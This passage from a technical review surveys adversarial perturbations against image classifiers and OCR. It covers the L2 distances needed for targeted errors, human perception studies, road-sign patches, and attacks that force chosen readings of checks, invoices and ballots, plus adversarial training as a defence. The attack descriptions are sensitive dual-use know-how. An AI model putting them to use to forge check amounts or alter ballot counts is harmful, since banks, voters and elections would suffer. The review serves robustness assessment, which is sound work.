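More recent work mostly measures untargeted distance. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023), another version of the SuperDeepFool paper, reports a median distance of 0.09 on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, where the Carlini-Wagner attack found 0.21. On a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images, the figures were 0.80 and 1.17. If targeted attacks overestimate the minimum distance by as much, the true random-target distance on an ordinary ImageNet network could be well below 0.84.

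In their July 2026 tests, Scionis and colleagues used the usual L2 budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet. Judging by the older targeted figures, these budgets are generous for an undefended network. The CIFAR-10 budget is about the average distance to the hardest class. The ImageNet budget is 1.4 times the corresponding ImageNet distance by the 2016 figure and 2.5 times by DDN's. Few targeted distances are available for newer designs such as vision transformers, so anyone who needs one will probably have to measure it.

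### What a distance means for each pixel

Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of pixel values n gives the root-mean-square change per value. Multiplying by 255 converts it to grey levels:

change in grey levels = 255 × ‖δ‖₂ / √n

| Images | Values per image | Random-target norm, 2016 | Change per value | Change per value at a norm of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.76 | 16 levels | 9.1 levels |
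| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.33 | 1.5 levels | 4.6 levels |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 0.96 | 0.47 levels | 0.49 levels |

An image file stores only whole levels, so a norm of 0.96 might mean that 22% of the values change by one level and the rest stay the same. Few screens would show the difference, and few people would notice it.

Carlini and Wagner say that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one grey level. Their averages suggest that this worked on some images but not on typical ones. The largest change to any value averaged 0.006 (about 1.5 grey levels) for a random target and 0.01 (about 2.6 levels) for the hardest target.

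The last column of the table shows one reason why changes with equal norms are not equally visible. When spread evenly, a change of the same norm alters each value in an ImageNet photograph about 19 times less than in a digit image. Visibility also depends on the background. A grey speck stands out against the plain black that fills most of a digit image, while fur or grass can hide a change of the same size. The norm also doesn't depend on where the change is. If a change with a norm of 0.96 were spread evenly over a patch of only 10 by 10 pixels, each colour value there would move by 14 levels.

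Carlini and Wagner judged none of the L2 changes they illustrate on CIFAR-10 photographs to be visible, and almost none of those on digits. One of the few visible changes made the classifier label a 7 as a 6.

### How much further is a chosen class?

In the figures above, a random target is 1.3 to 1.4 times as far as the nearest wrong class on MNIST, 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 to 3 times on ImageNet. The hardest target is 1.8 to 1.9 times as far on MNIST and about 3 times on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it is 6.9 times as far by the 2016 figures but 3.4 times by DDN's, so a poor search can make a chosen class look much safer than it is.

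Ratios would tend to grow with the number of classes even if each class were no harder to reach, because the untargeted distance is the smallest of nine distances on MNIST and of 999 on ImageNet. The 2016 ratio for CIFAR-10 is also a little too high because its nearest-class average includes a distance of zero for every photograph the network already misclassifies. If the network misclassified 14.5% of the photographs, as Rony and colleagues' network did, the average for the rest was about 0.20 and the ratio about 1.7.

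Training a network on attacked images raises both distances on CIFAR-10, but it does not raise the distance to a chosen class disproportionately. The next table uses the smallest median L2 norm that any attack found in the tests by Pintor and colleagues.

| Network | Any error | Chosen class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 1.41 | 2.27 | 1.6 |
| Digits, trained on L-infinity attacks | 1.23 | 1.89 | 1.5 |
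| Digits, trained on L2 attacks | 2.50 | 3.19 | 1.3 |
| Digits, trained for provable robustness | 0.79 | 1.33 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L-infinity attacks | 0.61 | 1.03 | 1.7 |
| The same, with extra training data | 0.69 | 1.21 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 attacks | 0.91 | 1.38 | 1.5 |

Two of the defended digit networks are easier to fool than the ordinary one. Both were trained to resist L-infinity attacks, and that training seems to have made them more vulnerable by the L2 measure. A better attack has reversed the ranking from 2018, when Rony and colleagues combined three attacks and found a median untargeted distance of 1.83 for what appears to be the same L-infinity-trained network, against 1.39 for an ordinary one.

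The typical ratio of targeted to untargeted distance is a poor guide to any one particular error. Doubling a CIFAR-10 network's untargeted distance gives a fair estimate of the targeted distance for a randomly chosen class, but the class that would be harmful to predict by mistake may be the nearest or the furthest.

### Which classes lie close together

Errors tend to land on similar classes. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, collected 289,244 adversarial images that one network had produced and that also fooled another. They used seven networks, including two vision transformers. About 71% of the images received a label that had been among the second network's top five for the unaltered photograph. (The count printed in the paper works out at 75%.)

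They also used ImageNet's family tree of classes to see where the errors went.

| Original image | Classes in the group | Errors that stay in the group | If errors were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or other canine | 130 | 85% | 13% |
| Bird | 59 | 71% | 6% |
| Insect | 27 | 57% | 3% |
| Cat or other feline | 13 | 51% | 1% |

The last column is calculated from the group sizes. Dogs have the highest share of errors within their group, mainly because ImageNet has so many kinds of dog. Relative to chance, the share is highest for cats. Both attacks made large changes to the images, with an L-infinity limit of 38/255 in one and a confidence parameter of 20 in the other, so the results show which classes the images are mistaken for but not how far away each class is.

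Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog for another should count the same as misreading a road sign. It shouldn't in a safety assessment. An untargeted distance on ImageNet may often be the distance to a mistake nobody would care about.

For a linear classifier, the distance to another class is the original class's lead over it divided by the steepness, which is how quickly that lead changes as the image changes. This formula suggests why similar classes are often close, but not always. A similar class usually has a high score already, so the lead over it is small. But similar classes also respond to many of the same features, so the lead changes slowly. If the lead over a second breed of dog were 2 and the steepness were 4, that breed would be 0.5 away. A ship, with a lead of 12 and a steepness of 8, would be 1.5 away. If the steepness for the second breed were only 1,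 that breed would be 2 away, farther than the ship.

Other kinds of attack show the same tendency. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) found that changing a single pixel could easily get a CIFAR-10 image of a dog (class 5) classified as a cat (class 3), but hardly ever as a ship (class 8). *Scratch that!* (2019), which drew scratches on images, needed relatively few queries to get trucks and cars mistaken for each other, even though they were the hardest images to attack on average. A class that is hard to attack overall can therefore still be easy to push into one particular class. The paper also found that a hierarchy of word meanings didn't fully predict which pairs would be easy, so an assessor can't safely skip a target class because its name sounds unrelated.

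### When people notice, and when they change their answer

Rony and colleagues trained a digit network on DDN attacks, and some of the adversarial examples for it were no longer errors. In one, a 0 had become a 6. Past a certain size, the targeted distance no longer measures a mistake by the network, because a person would also give the image the new label.

For photographs, this seems to happen at norms far above those in the tables. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed altered photographs to people for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal they had seen. The changes were made with four versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three trained on attacked images. The pictures were 224 by 224 pixels, and most tests limited the L2 norm of the changes to 30.

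Changes computed on the ordinary network to make it classify an image as a chosen animal did not lead people to pick that animal. When the changes were computed on a network trained to resist changes of norm 3, people picked the chosen animal 60% of the time at a norm of 30, compared with 11% expected from guessing. When the goal was only to disrupt recognition, about 90% of answers at that norm no longer matched the original photograph. Blending in a real photograph of the chosen animal at the same norm had no effect. The robust network had evidently learned features that people also use.

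Some reference points for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels:

| L2 norm | Change per value | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.06 levels | Median nearest error, ordinary ResNet-50 |
| 0.80 | 0.5 levels | Median nearest error, ResNet-50 trained on attacked images |
| 3.0 | 2 levels | Customary test budget for ImageNet |
| 24 | 16 levels | Every value moves by 16 levels |
| 30 | 20 levels | People choose the attacker's animal 60% of the time |
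| 130 | 85 levels | Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs |

Changes much smaller than those needed to mislead a person can fool even the defended ResNet-50. But a classifier should not keep its label under every change of norm 30, because some changes of that size also alter the label a person would give.

The subjects were asked to name an animal, not to spot tampering, so the 60% doesn't show that the changes went unnoticed. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the changes disrupted recognition, so time pressure doesn't explain the result. An earlier experiment, from 2018, depended more on speed. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that it used targeted changes built against several networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the retina. These changes lowered people's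 accuracy by about 10% when the images appeared for only 60 to 70 milliseconds.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated images on networks' decision boundaries and used them to steer people towards one of two answers. The pairs that worked best included crab and insect, frog and turtle, and, less predictably, bird and monkey.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that take both images and text, tested whether people notice the changes. It showed them 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures and asked them to label each one as altered or unaltered. They flagged 42% of the altered pictures when the budget was 16 and 27.4% when it was 8. Those rates are hard to judge without knowing what share of the unaltered pictures people also flagged. They evidently flagged some, since their accuracy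 on unaltered pictures fell at the smaller budget.

The same paper's second test is more informative about norms. Ten people saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks with the same size limit of 16, and chose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because all 40 pictures were altered, these percentages compare the attacks with each other and don't measure how often people detect them. They still show that two changes with the same size limit can look very different.

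An assessor who needs to know what reviewers would catch can run a similar test on the actual images. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) is a useful model because it includes each photograph both unaltered and with perturbations limited to 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, so the answers show both false alarms and the size at which people begin to notice.

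### Objects in front of a camera

All these distances are for an attacker who can give the classifier exact pixel values. If the attacker alters a physical object instead, the change must pass through a printer, a lens and a sensor before it reaches the classifier.

The best-known demonstration is a 3D-printed toy turtle from 2017, which Anish Athalye and colleagues coloured so that an ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one pattern that works on average across many simulated views with different angles, distances and lighting. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* describes such patterns as more reliable at fooling networks and closer to human perception than ordinary adversarial changes.

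In the notation of a minimum-norm attack, the task becomes:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(T(x + δ)) = t for every transformation T on a list

If the list of views includes the unchanged one, the resulting distance can't be smaller than the ordinary targeted distance, because each extra view can only rule out perturbations. In practice, an attacker may accept a perturbation that works on most of the views.

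Random noise from the camera's sensor disrupts an attack less than the noise's L2 norm suggests. If the noise shifts every value of a 224-by-224 photograph by about two grey levels, its norm is about 3, larger than that of many attacks. But random changes mostly cancel out, so for a linear classifier with two classes, the noise typically moves the image only 2/255, or 0.008, towards or away from the boundary. An image exactly on the boundary would lose the target label half the time. Making the adversarial change longer by 0.016 would cut that to about 2%.

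Changes that affect the whole pattern do more damage. If the perturbation alternates between lighter and darker pixels, shifting the camera by one pixel inverts the pattern, and moving it back until two pixels merge into one erases the pattern. A printer may also fail to reproduce differences of half a grey level. The attacker therefore needs broad, strong patterns, which have a far larger norm than the fine ones that a minimum-norm search finds.

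Road signs are the usual test. Three studies from late 2025 show what current attacks can do:

- *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) aimed at specific misreadings of German and American signs, such as reading a lower speed limit as the highest one. Its classifiers were at least 98.7% accurate on unaltered signs. Turning a stop sign into any speed limit was the hardest change, probably because the two look so different.
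- *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) filmed altered signs outdoors in sunshine, under cloud and at night. For speed-limit signs, the attack transferred to a detector called Faster R-CNN 84% of the time.
- *The Outline of Deception* (2025) put patches along the edges of signs and photographed printed copies from several distances and angles. With full access to the model, it succeeded close to 80% of the time. The copies were on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs.

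The last two rates are general success rates, so an assessor shouldn't use them to estimate success for one chosen misreading, which the near-infrared study treats as the harder goal. In the eyeglass experiments described earlier, success varied widely from one chosen target to another.

Physical changes can have very large norms. A patch that covers a tenth of a 224-by-224 photograph and moves each value there by half the full range has an L2 norm of about 61. That is about 20 times the usual ImageNet budget of 3, and twice the norm at which Gaziv and colleagues could redirect people's answers. Yet a driver would still read a sign with such a patch on it, because the rest of the sign is unchanged. A classifier that resisted every change of norm 3 would pass a demanding test by current standards, but that result would provide almost no evidence about whether a sticker could fool it.

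## Forcing chosen readings in document processing

Document-processing software turns an image of a page into text, an amount or a decision, and another program may act on the result before anyone looks at the page. An attacker usually wants a specific misreading, such as a larger amount, because gibberish would not help them.

### How a page differs from a photograph

Most of a page is plain white, so noise is easy to see. White pixels already have the highest possible value and black pixels the lowest, so an attack can only darken blank paper and only lighten solid black ink. *FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) found that replacing a letter took 72% less change on a grey background than on a white one.

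Many programs also binarise the page, turning each pixel black or white depending on which side of a threshold it falls. Any change that leaves a pixel on the same side of the threshold disappears. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, tried their altered images on OCRopus, an optical character recognition (OCR) program that converts images of text into characters. Binarisation removed almost the entire change, and the attack failed.

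An OCR program outputs a string of characters instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. The targeted distance still applies if we treat every possible string as a class, so that d_t is the size of the smallest change that makes the program output exactly the string t. Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, can output 110 symbols, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ strings of eight characters. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so an attack that accepts any error will often produce text that is obviously wrong.

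Modern OCR programs read a whole line at once. At each of many positions along the line, the network gives a probability to every symbol and to a blank. In the simplest version, the program takes the most probable symbol at each position, merges repeats and removes blanks, so that c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". Many other sequences also reduce to "cat", and the probability of the word is the sum over all of them:

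p(t) = sum, over every sequence that reduces to t, of the product of its symbols' probabilities

A targeted attack can use −log p(t) as its loss.

The network also reads each letter in the context of its neighbours. Song and Shmatikov point out that a change that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally", so an attacker has to compute a new change for each line. An attacker can also change how the network reads a letter without altering the letter itself. Chen and colleagues changed only an area beside the letter they wanted to replace and still succeeded in 36% to 83% of cases, depending on the font.

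### When pixels are only black or white

If every pixel is 0 or 1 both before and after the attack, each entry of δ is −1, 0 or 1. Its square is 1 if the pixel flips and 0 if it doesn't, so

‖δ‖₂² = δ₁² + … + δₙ² = number of flipped pixels

Each flip changes a pixel's value by 1, so flipping k pixels gives an L2 norm of √k. A search for the fewest flips therefore also minimizes the L2 norm, even if its designers never mention L2. The L-infinity norm can't distinguish between these attacks because it equals 1 however many pixels flip.

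The formula changes if the attacker can submit a greyscale image that the program then binarises. With a threshold of 0.5, a black or white pixel has to move just past halfway, so k flips need a norm of about 0.5√k. Grey pixels at the edges of letters can need even less. An assessor should therefore measure the change to the submitted image, before binarisation.

Attacks that take small steps along a gradient don't work directly on black-and-white images, because rounding undoes each step. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) introduced SCAR, an attack that flips one pixel at a time. It uses the model's scores for possible readings but doesn't need the weights. SCAR flips only pixels on the border between black and white, where a flip looks like slightly ragged print.

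A simpler version without the border rule changed the label of 80% of black-and-white MNIST digits by flipping at most 7 of their 784 pixels, an L2 norm of at most 2.6. The attack chooses the flips greedily, so fewer might have been enough.

For about half of 100 images of four-letter words, flipping a single pixel made Tesseract output a different English word. This is the smallest possible change to a black-and-white image, so the attack reached the exact minimum for those images, an L2 norm of 1. However, any other English word counted as a success, so the result doesn't show how many pixels an attacker would have to flip to produce a chosen word.

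Black-and-white classifiers don't have to be this fragile in principle. Balkanski and colleagues prove that for images with d pixels and m classes, there is a linear classifier in which every class contains at least one image that keeps its label under any

d/4 − √(2d log m) / 2

flips. For 784 pixels and ten classes, this is about 166. But the proof uses random weights, so it doesn't show that an accurate digit reader could be as robust.

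### Turning words into their opposites

Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract with full access to its weights. They chose 120 pairs of similar-looking words with opposite meanings, such as "presence" and "absence", and printed the words in 16 font styles as digital images. The attack minimised the squared L2 norm of the perturbation plus a constant times the loss, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. In 14 of the 16 styles, Tesseract output the opposite word for at least 90% of the images. The lowest rate was 79%, for regular Courier.

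The average L2 norm ranged from 2.73 to 3.36, depending on the style. Tesseract's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so if the norms use that scale, they are about 1.4 to 1.7 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The norms are probably larger than necessary, because Song and Shmatikov fixed c at 20 instead of searching for the best value for each image.

Tesseract outputs nothing when an image seems too noisy, which limits how large a change can be. It rejected one altered image of the word "implicitly" even though the change had a norm of only 2.34, below the average for successful attacks. In such programs, a larger change can make a successful attack fail, so an attack that uses its whole budget may fail to force a reading that a smaller change would produce.

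In whole documents, the attack changed "Tuesday, May 19" to "Thursday, May 21" and "5 minutes" to "50 minutes" in one email. In another, it turned a planned increase in US forces in Afghanistan into a decrease. Words from the list of opposites appeared in 2,207 of the 7,945 emails in the collection, so an attacker would often find a suitable word to change.

Song and Shmatikov also tested programs that classify the text Tesseract outputs. They chose replacement words that would mislead these classifiers, then altered the images to make Tesseract output those words.

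| Later program | Tesseract output the intended text | Effect on the later program | L2 norm per changed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges short film reviews as positive or negative | 92% | Accuracy fell from 100% to 5% | 3.04 |
| Does the same for longer reviews | 88.7% | Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% | 3.25 |
| Sorts documents into four topics | 84.8% | 86.3% of texts got the chosen topic | 2.56 |

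The program that judged longer reviews failed even when Tesseract's output differed from the intended text. An attacker who cares only about the final decision can therefore accept any text that produces it.

The norms in the last column are per word. Changes to separate words don't overlap, so their squared norms add up, and k changes of norm 3 have a combined norm of 3√k. For ten words, that would be about 9.5.

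Beerens and Higham (2023) later attacked TrOCR in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*. TrOCR reads text with transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In their best-known example, an invisible change to an image of the handwritten sentence "A robot may not injure a human being" made TrOCR read "may now injure", the output the researchers had chosen.

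They tested the attack on 1,861 images of handwritten text. In each one, they picked a token (a word or part of a word) at random and tried to replace it with the model's tenth most likely choice, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. An adapted Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 25.7% of the images, while two simpler attacks succeeded on about 8.5%. The successful changes had an L2 norm of about 0.3% of the image's norm. On a mostly white image, that is a root-mean-square change of about 0.8 grey levels.

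TrOCR is probably easier to attack than the 25.7% suggests, because each attack had at most 50 steps and used a single value of c. The norms are also loose upper bounds on the smallest change needed, because each attack stopped as soon as it reached the target, without then reducing the change.

### Hiding the change in a watermark or the ink

Chen and colleagues tried to solve the white-background problem by placing the change inside a grey watermark, which people are used to ignoring. With full access to the weights of the OCR program Calamari, they succeeded on every image, replacing either single letters or whole words. They report that replacing single letters took 60% less change on average than without a watermark.

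The 60% figure seems to leave out the watermark itself. The watermark darkens white paper by 81 grey levels, so covering 1% of an image would add about 66 to the mean squared error. The reported errors for single-letter watermark attacks range from 0.7 to 44, so they must measure the change from an image that already contains the watermark. The altered image is therefore much further from the original page than the 60% suggests. It may still look more innocent, but the L2 norm doesn't measure that.

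Even without optimisation, a plain watermark cut Calamari's accuracy from 100% on the original images to between 53% and 77% for four of the fonts and to 7% for Courier. An attacker who wanted only to cause misreadings would hardly need an adversarial attack.

Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial ink*, instead left the background untouched and changed only the pen strokes. In its L2 version, their attack solves the usual minimum-norm problem with one more condition:

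δᵢ = 0 wherever the original image has no ink

The altered digits look as if they came from a blotchy pen or a faulty printer. Restricting an attack to ink-only changes can never reduce the minimum norm, and in 900 targeted attacks on MNIST digits, these changes needed larger norms than unrestricted ones.

The restriction also affects which wrong answer is nearest. For images of a 9, the nearest wrong digit was most often a 7 (42% of cases) when any pixel could change, but a 4 (63%) when only the ink could. Removing the top of the loop turns a 9 into one common form of 4. On a check, an attacker may therefore be able to reach different amounts by fading the ink than by adding specks. Beerens and Higham left tests on checks and whole documents to future work. A program that converts each pixel to black or white would ignore any fading too slight to cross the threshold.

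### Bank checks and amounts that must agree

A check states its amount in digits and again in words. In the bank software that Balkanski and colleagues studied, separate models read the two amounts, and the software flags the check if the models disagree or are not confident enough. An attack that turns "100" into "900" therefore fails unless the words are also read as "nine hundred".

The two amounts occupy different parts of the image, so the numbers of flips add up:

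flips to reach amount t = flips in the digits + flips in the words

The attacker needs an amount that is easy to reach in both the digits and the words. A handwritten 1 may look like a 7, but "one" doesn't look much like "seven". The numbers below are invented for a $100 check.

| Wrong amount | Flips in the digits | Flips in the words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| $700 | 4 | 31 | 35 |
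| $900 | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The easiest error takes 4 flips in one field and 9 in the other, 13 in total, but the two resulting amounts disagree. Making both fields give the same wrong amount takes at least 24 flips. An attacker may also be unable to tell which wrong amount is easiest to force, because each model gives scores only for its few most probable amounts, and the true amount may be the only one on both lists.

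Balkanski and colleagues licensed the software from companies that supply most of the major US banks. They attacked digital images of 111 checks and got both models to read the same wrong amount on 19 of them, or 17.1%. In one case, the software read a check for $401 as $701, with at least 80% confidence in both fields.

The paper reports that 76.5% of the successful attacks had a confidence of at least 50% in both fields, although no whole number out of 19 gives that percentage. These high-confidence attacks flipped an average of 12 pixels in the digits and 15 in the words, an L2 norm of about 5, in images 1,000 pixels wide. They took about 1,600 queries for the digits and 8,800 for the words.

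SCAR succeeded nearly every time against single models that read handwritten digits or letters, but its success rate dropped to 17.1% against the commercial models. Much of the drop probably came from requiring the two amounts to agree. The commercial models may also have been harder to fool, and the cost of queries limited the attack.

A forger would probably succeed less than 17.1% of the time, because the attack targeted whichever wrong amount both models rated most plausible, and that amount could be smaller than the true one. The cost matrix described earlier for a check forger assigns zero cost to such an error. Balkanski and colleagues also don't report printing or depositing an altered check. They argue that a fraudster could avoid printing, but they don't report testing that.

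### Questions about an invoice

Some newer programs skip OCR and answer questions directly from the image of a page. *Counterfeit Answers* (Pintore, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) attacks two of them, Pix2Struct and Donut, using 1,000 invoices with five questions each. It assumes the attacker has the model's weights and knows the question in advance. An attacker might know the question if a company asks the same one about every invoice.

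These programs generate an answer one token at a time. For Donut, the usual training loss stopped improving before the attack reached its target. Pintore and colleagues replaced it with a loss that subtracts the target token's logit from the highest logit at each position in the target answer, then averages the differences. This extends the Carlini-Wagner loss from a single label to a whole answer.

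| Change allowed | Pix2Struct gave the chosen answer | Donut gave the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page | Nearly 100% (limit of 8 grey levels) | Just under 80% (limit of 32) |
| One square patch, limit of 96 grey levels | Nearly 100% | Under 20% |

These rates are for one question. Forcing chosen answers to several questions at once was harder, and against Donut the attack almost always failed with two. This suggests that comparing an invoice's total with other fields could help, as it seems to for bank checks. But the experiment didn't test that directly, because the chosen answers were fixed phrases such as "No Answer" and "Retry". Pintore and colleagues say the method would work for any text, including amounts of money, but they don't report results for amounts.

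They saved each altered page as an image file and tested it on an unmodified copy of the model, so the changes survived rounding and resizing. However, they used a fixed L-infinity budget and did not search for the smallest change. On a page with a million pixel values, a limit of 8 grey levels allows an L2 norm of up to 31.

Pintore and colleagues also cite a 2025 attack on document classifiers, which sort pages by type, that disguises the change as a stamp.

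### Printing and scanning

Success on digital images is weak evidence that an attack will survive printing and scanning. A laser printer imitates grey with patterns of black dots, and a scanner adds noise and may shift the page slightly. Song and Shmatikov made Tesseract read a printed and scanned "superiority" as "inferiority", but they had to optimise the change for different image scales and for high confidence, which raised its norm to 14.3, about five times the usual size. Most changes large enough to survive scanning made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy.

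Ballots provide much more evidence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has taken over a company that prints ballots and wants a blank bubble beside a candidate's name to count as a vote. A bubble can be read only as marked or blank. They trained six models on images of 40 by 50 pixels but did not test any voting machine in use.

Their digital tests also show that an attack can fail even on a model with no defence. On one network, an attack using cross-entropy left accuracy at 64% even when it could change every pixel by any amount. An attack using the difference in logits reduced accuracy to zero with a limit of only 4 grey levels. The cross-entropy attack failed because softmax gradients were rounded to zero, as in defensive distillation, but here the rounding resulted from ordinary training.

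The physical test used 500 altered blank bubbles, printed on an office laser printer and then scanned. The alterations were limited to 16 grey levels, which was judged imperceptible on paper and allows an L2 norm of up to 2.8. At this limit, about 99% of the bubbles fooled the weakest model, a simple linear classifier, but none fooled the most resilient models. Some networks that were easy to fool digitally resisted the printed attacks fairly well, so the digital results predicted the physical ones poorly.

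Even a low success rate can matter in a close race. Suppose that 45% of voters choose one candidate, 43% choose the other and 12% leave the race blank. Every ballot carries a change that favours the second candidate, and it works 10% of the time. When it works on a blank race, the machine counts a vote for the second candidate. When it works on a ballot marked for the first candidate, the machine reports a double vote, and 30% of those voters submit the ballot anyway, which cancels their vote. The second candidate then wins by 44.2% to 43.7%. This example follows one by Mahmood and colleagues, with the vote shares corrected to total 100%. The paper ballots still show what voters marked, so a hand audit could reveal that the result was wrong.

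*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, March 2026) followed this up with 144,000 printed and scanned examples, comparing six attacks on four models. Attacks with an L2 or L-infinity limit were the most effective digitally. After printing and scanning, the most effective attacks had an L1 or L2 limit, depending on the model. L2 was therefore the only norm among the most effective in both settings.

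### How strong the evidence is

Few of these studies measure a true minimum L2 distance.

| Study | Access | How the attack controlled size | Tested on paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Shmatikov | Weights | L2 penalty with a fixed c | Yes, with one success shown |
| Balkanski and colleagues | Scores | Number of flips, chosen greedily | None reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Weights | Limit on each step, or an L2 penalty | None reported |
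| Beerens and Higham, ink | Weights or scores | Smallest L2 norm, ink only | None reported |
| Beerens and Higham, TrOCR | Weights | L2 penalty, stopping at the first success | None reported |
| Mahmood and colleagues | Weights | L-infinity limit | Yes |
| Pintore and colleagues | Weights | L-infinity limit | None reported |
| Kamal and colleagues | Weights | Six kinds of limit, including L2 | Yes |

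The ink attack is closest to the standard problem, but it was tested only on small images of single digits. Only the single-pixel changes to Tesseract's input are proven to be minimal. The printed examples all came from attacks designed for a strong effect, either within a fixed budget or with high confidence. A minimum-norm change, which stops at the decision boundary, would probably work less well when printed.

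The commercial check software is also the only product in the table sold to banks, and that test is from 2020. Developers now test general-purpose image-and-text models with questions about documents, but none of these eight studies included an attack on such a model.

None of them describes a real fraud committed this way, either. Balkanski and colleagues cite $1.3 billion in US check fraud losses in 2018, but that figure covers all check fraud. The lack of known cases fits what Apruzzese and colleagues found. Like the empty incident database, though, it is only weak evidence that no such fraud has happened.

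## Making chosen errors harder to force

If a bank finds that changing a few pixels makes its classifier read a $100 check as $900, it can change the classifier so that the error requires a larger perturbation. It can also change its procedures so that the error does less damage. Most published defences change the classifier, and nearly all of them aim to prevent every error, not just the harmful ones.

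### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, an attack runs inside the training loop. At each step, the software attacks the current network on a batch of training images, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. It then attacks the updated network. The standard version, from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, trains on the worst example within a budget ε:

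minimise over the weights: the average of [ max L(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε ]

Rony and colleagues instead train on the nearest adversarial example, which DDN finds in 100 steps. Suppose the budget is 1 and the decision boundary is 0.3 away from an image. Madry's method trains on a change of norm 1, far past the boundary, while DDN training uses a change of norm about 0.3. The aim is to push the boundary outwards a little at each step. If the nearest adversarial example is further away than the budget, DDN training shortens the change to fit the budget.

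The attack used in training has to be strong. With a one-step attack, the network can learn to produce gradients that lead the attack to easy examples. The network then resists that attack but not multi-step attacks.

The early CIFAR-10 results, from 2018, are untargeted.

| Training | Mean distance to the nearest error | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Robust accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.13 | 0.1% | 0% |
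| Madry | 0.66 | 56.1% | 24.4% |
| DDN | 0.86 | 67.6% | 39.9% |

DDN's lead doesn't show that training on the nearest example is better than training on the worst one, because Madry and colleagues had trained their public network against L-infinity attacks, and the norm used in training matters a great deal. Scionis and colleagues tested two networks of the same design, one trained for L2 and the other for L-infinity. Under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, the L2-trained network correctly labelled 77.1% of images and the L-infinity-trained network 65.3%, a gap as large as DDN's lead. Under L-infinity attacks the order reversed, with 44.0% for the L2-trained network and 57.4% for the other.

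### The current L2 records

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks defended networks by the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has found. As of mid-2026, its leading CIFAR-10 network for the L2 norm had a robust accuracy of 84.97% at a budget of 0.5 and labeled 95.54% of unaltered images correctly. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) built this network in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by adding images made by a generative model to the training data. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

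Bunzel gives a higher record, 87.28%, for a network with MeanSparse, an addition that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone and is probably too high. Croce and colleagues rank the same network second, behind the one with 84.97%. MeanSparse has also lost its lead in the L-infinity rankings. On CIFAR-10, an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered its robust accuracy on RobustBench from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network it builds on. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the 42.66% measured without the addition.

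The 84.97% figure is more believable. Scionis and colleagues didn't test that network, but their largest test suite and AutoAttack gave results within 0.1 percentage points of each other on four other CIFAR-10 networks trained for L2.

RobustBench has no L2 ranking for ImageNet. The highest robust accuracy in Scionis and colleagues' tests was 31.3% at an L2 budget of 3.0, compared with 34.3% under AutoAttack. All ten of their ImageNet networks were trained against L-infinity attacks, so a network trained against L2 attacks would probably do better.

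These gains come with lower accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel found that 20 CIFAR-10 networks defended against L2 attacks were on average 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design, and 7.7 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, which is 99.5% accurate. The 30 ImageNet networks, all defended against L-infinity attacks, were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. The comparison by design may understate the loss, because some defended networks had extra training images.

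Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is an attack within the budget, and that training raises robust accuracy from zero to 85%. Per 1,000 images, the training prevents 0.85 forced errors and adds 35 ordinary ones. It reduces total harm only if a forced error does more than about 41 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That may well be true for a door lock or a payment system, but not for a photo album.

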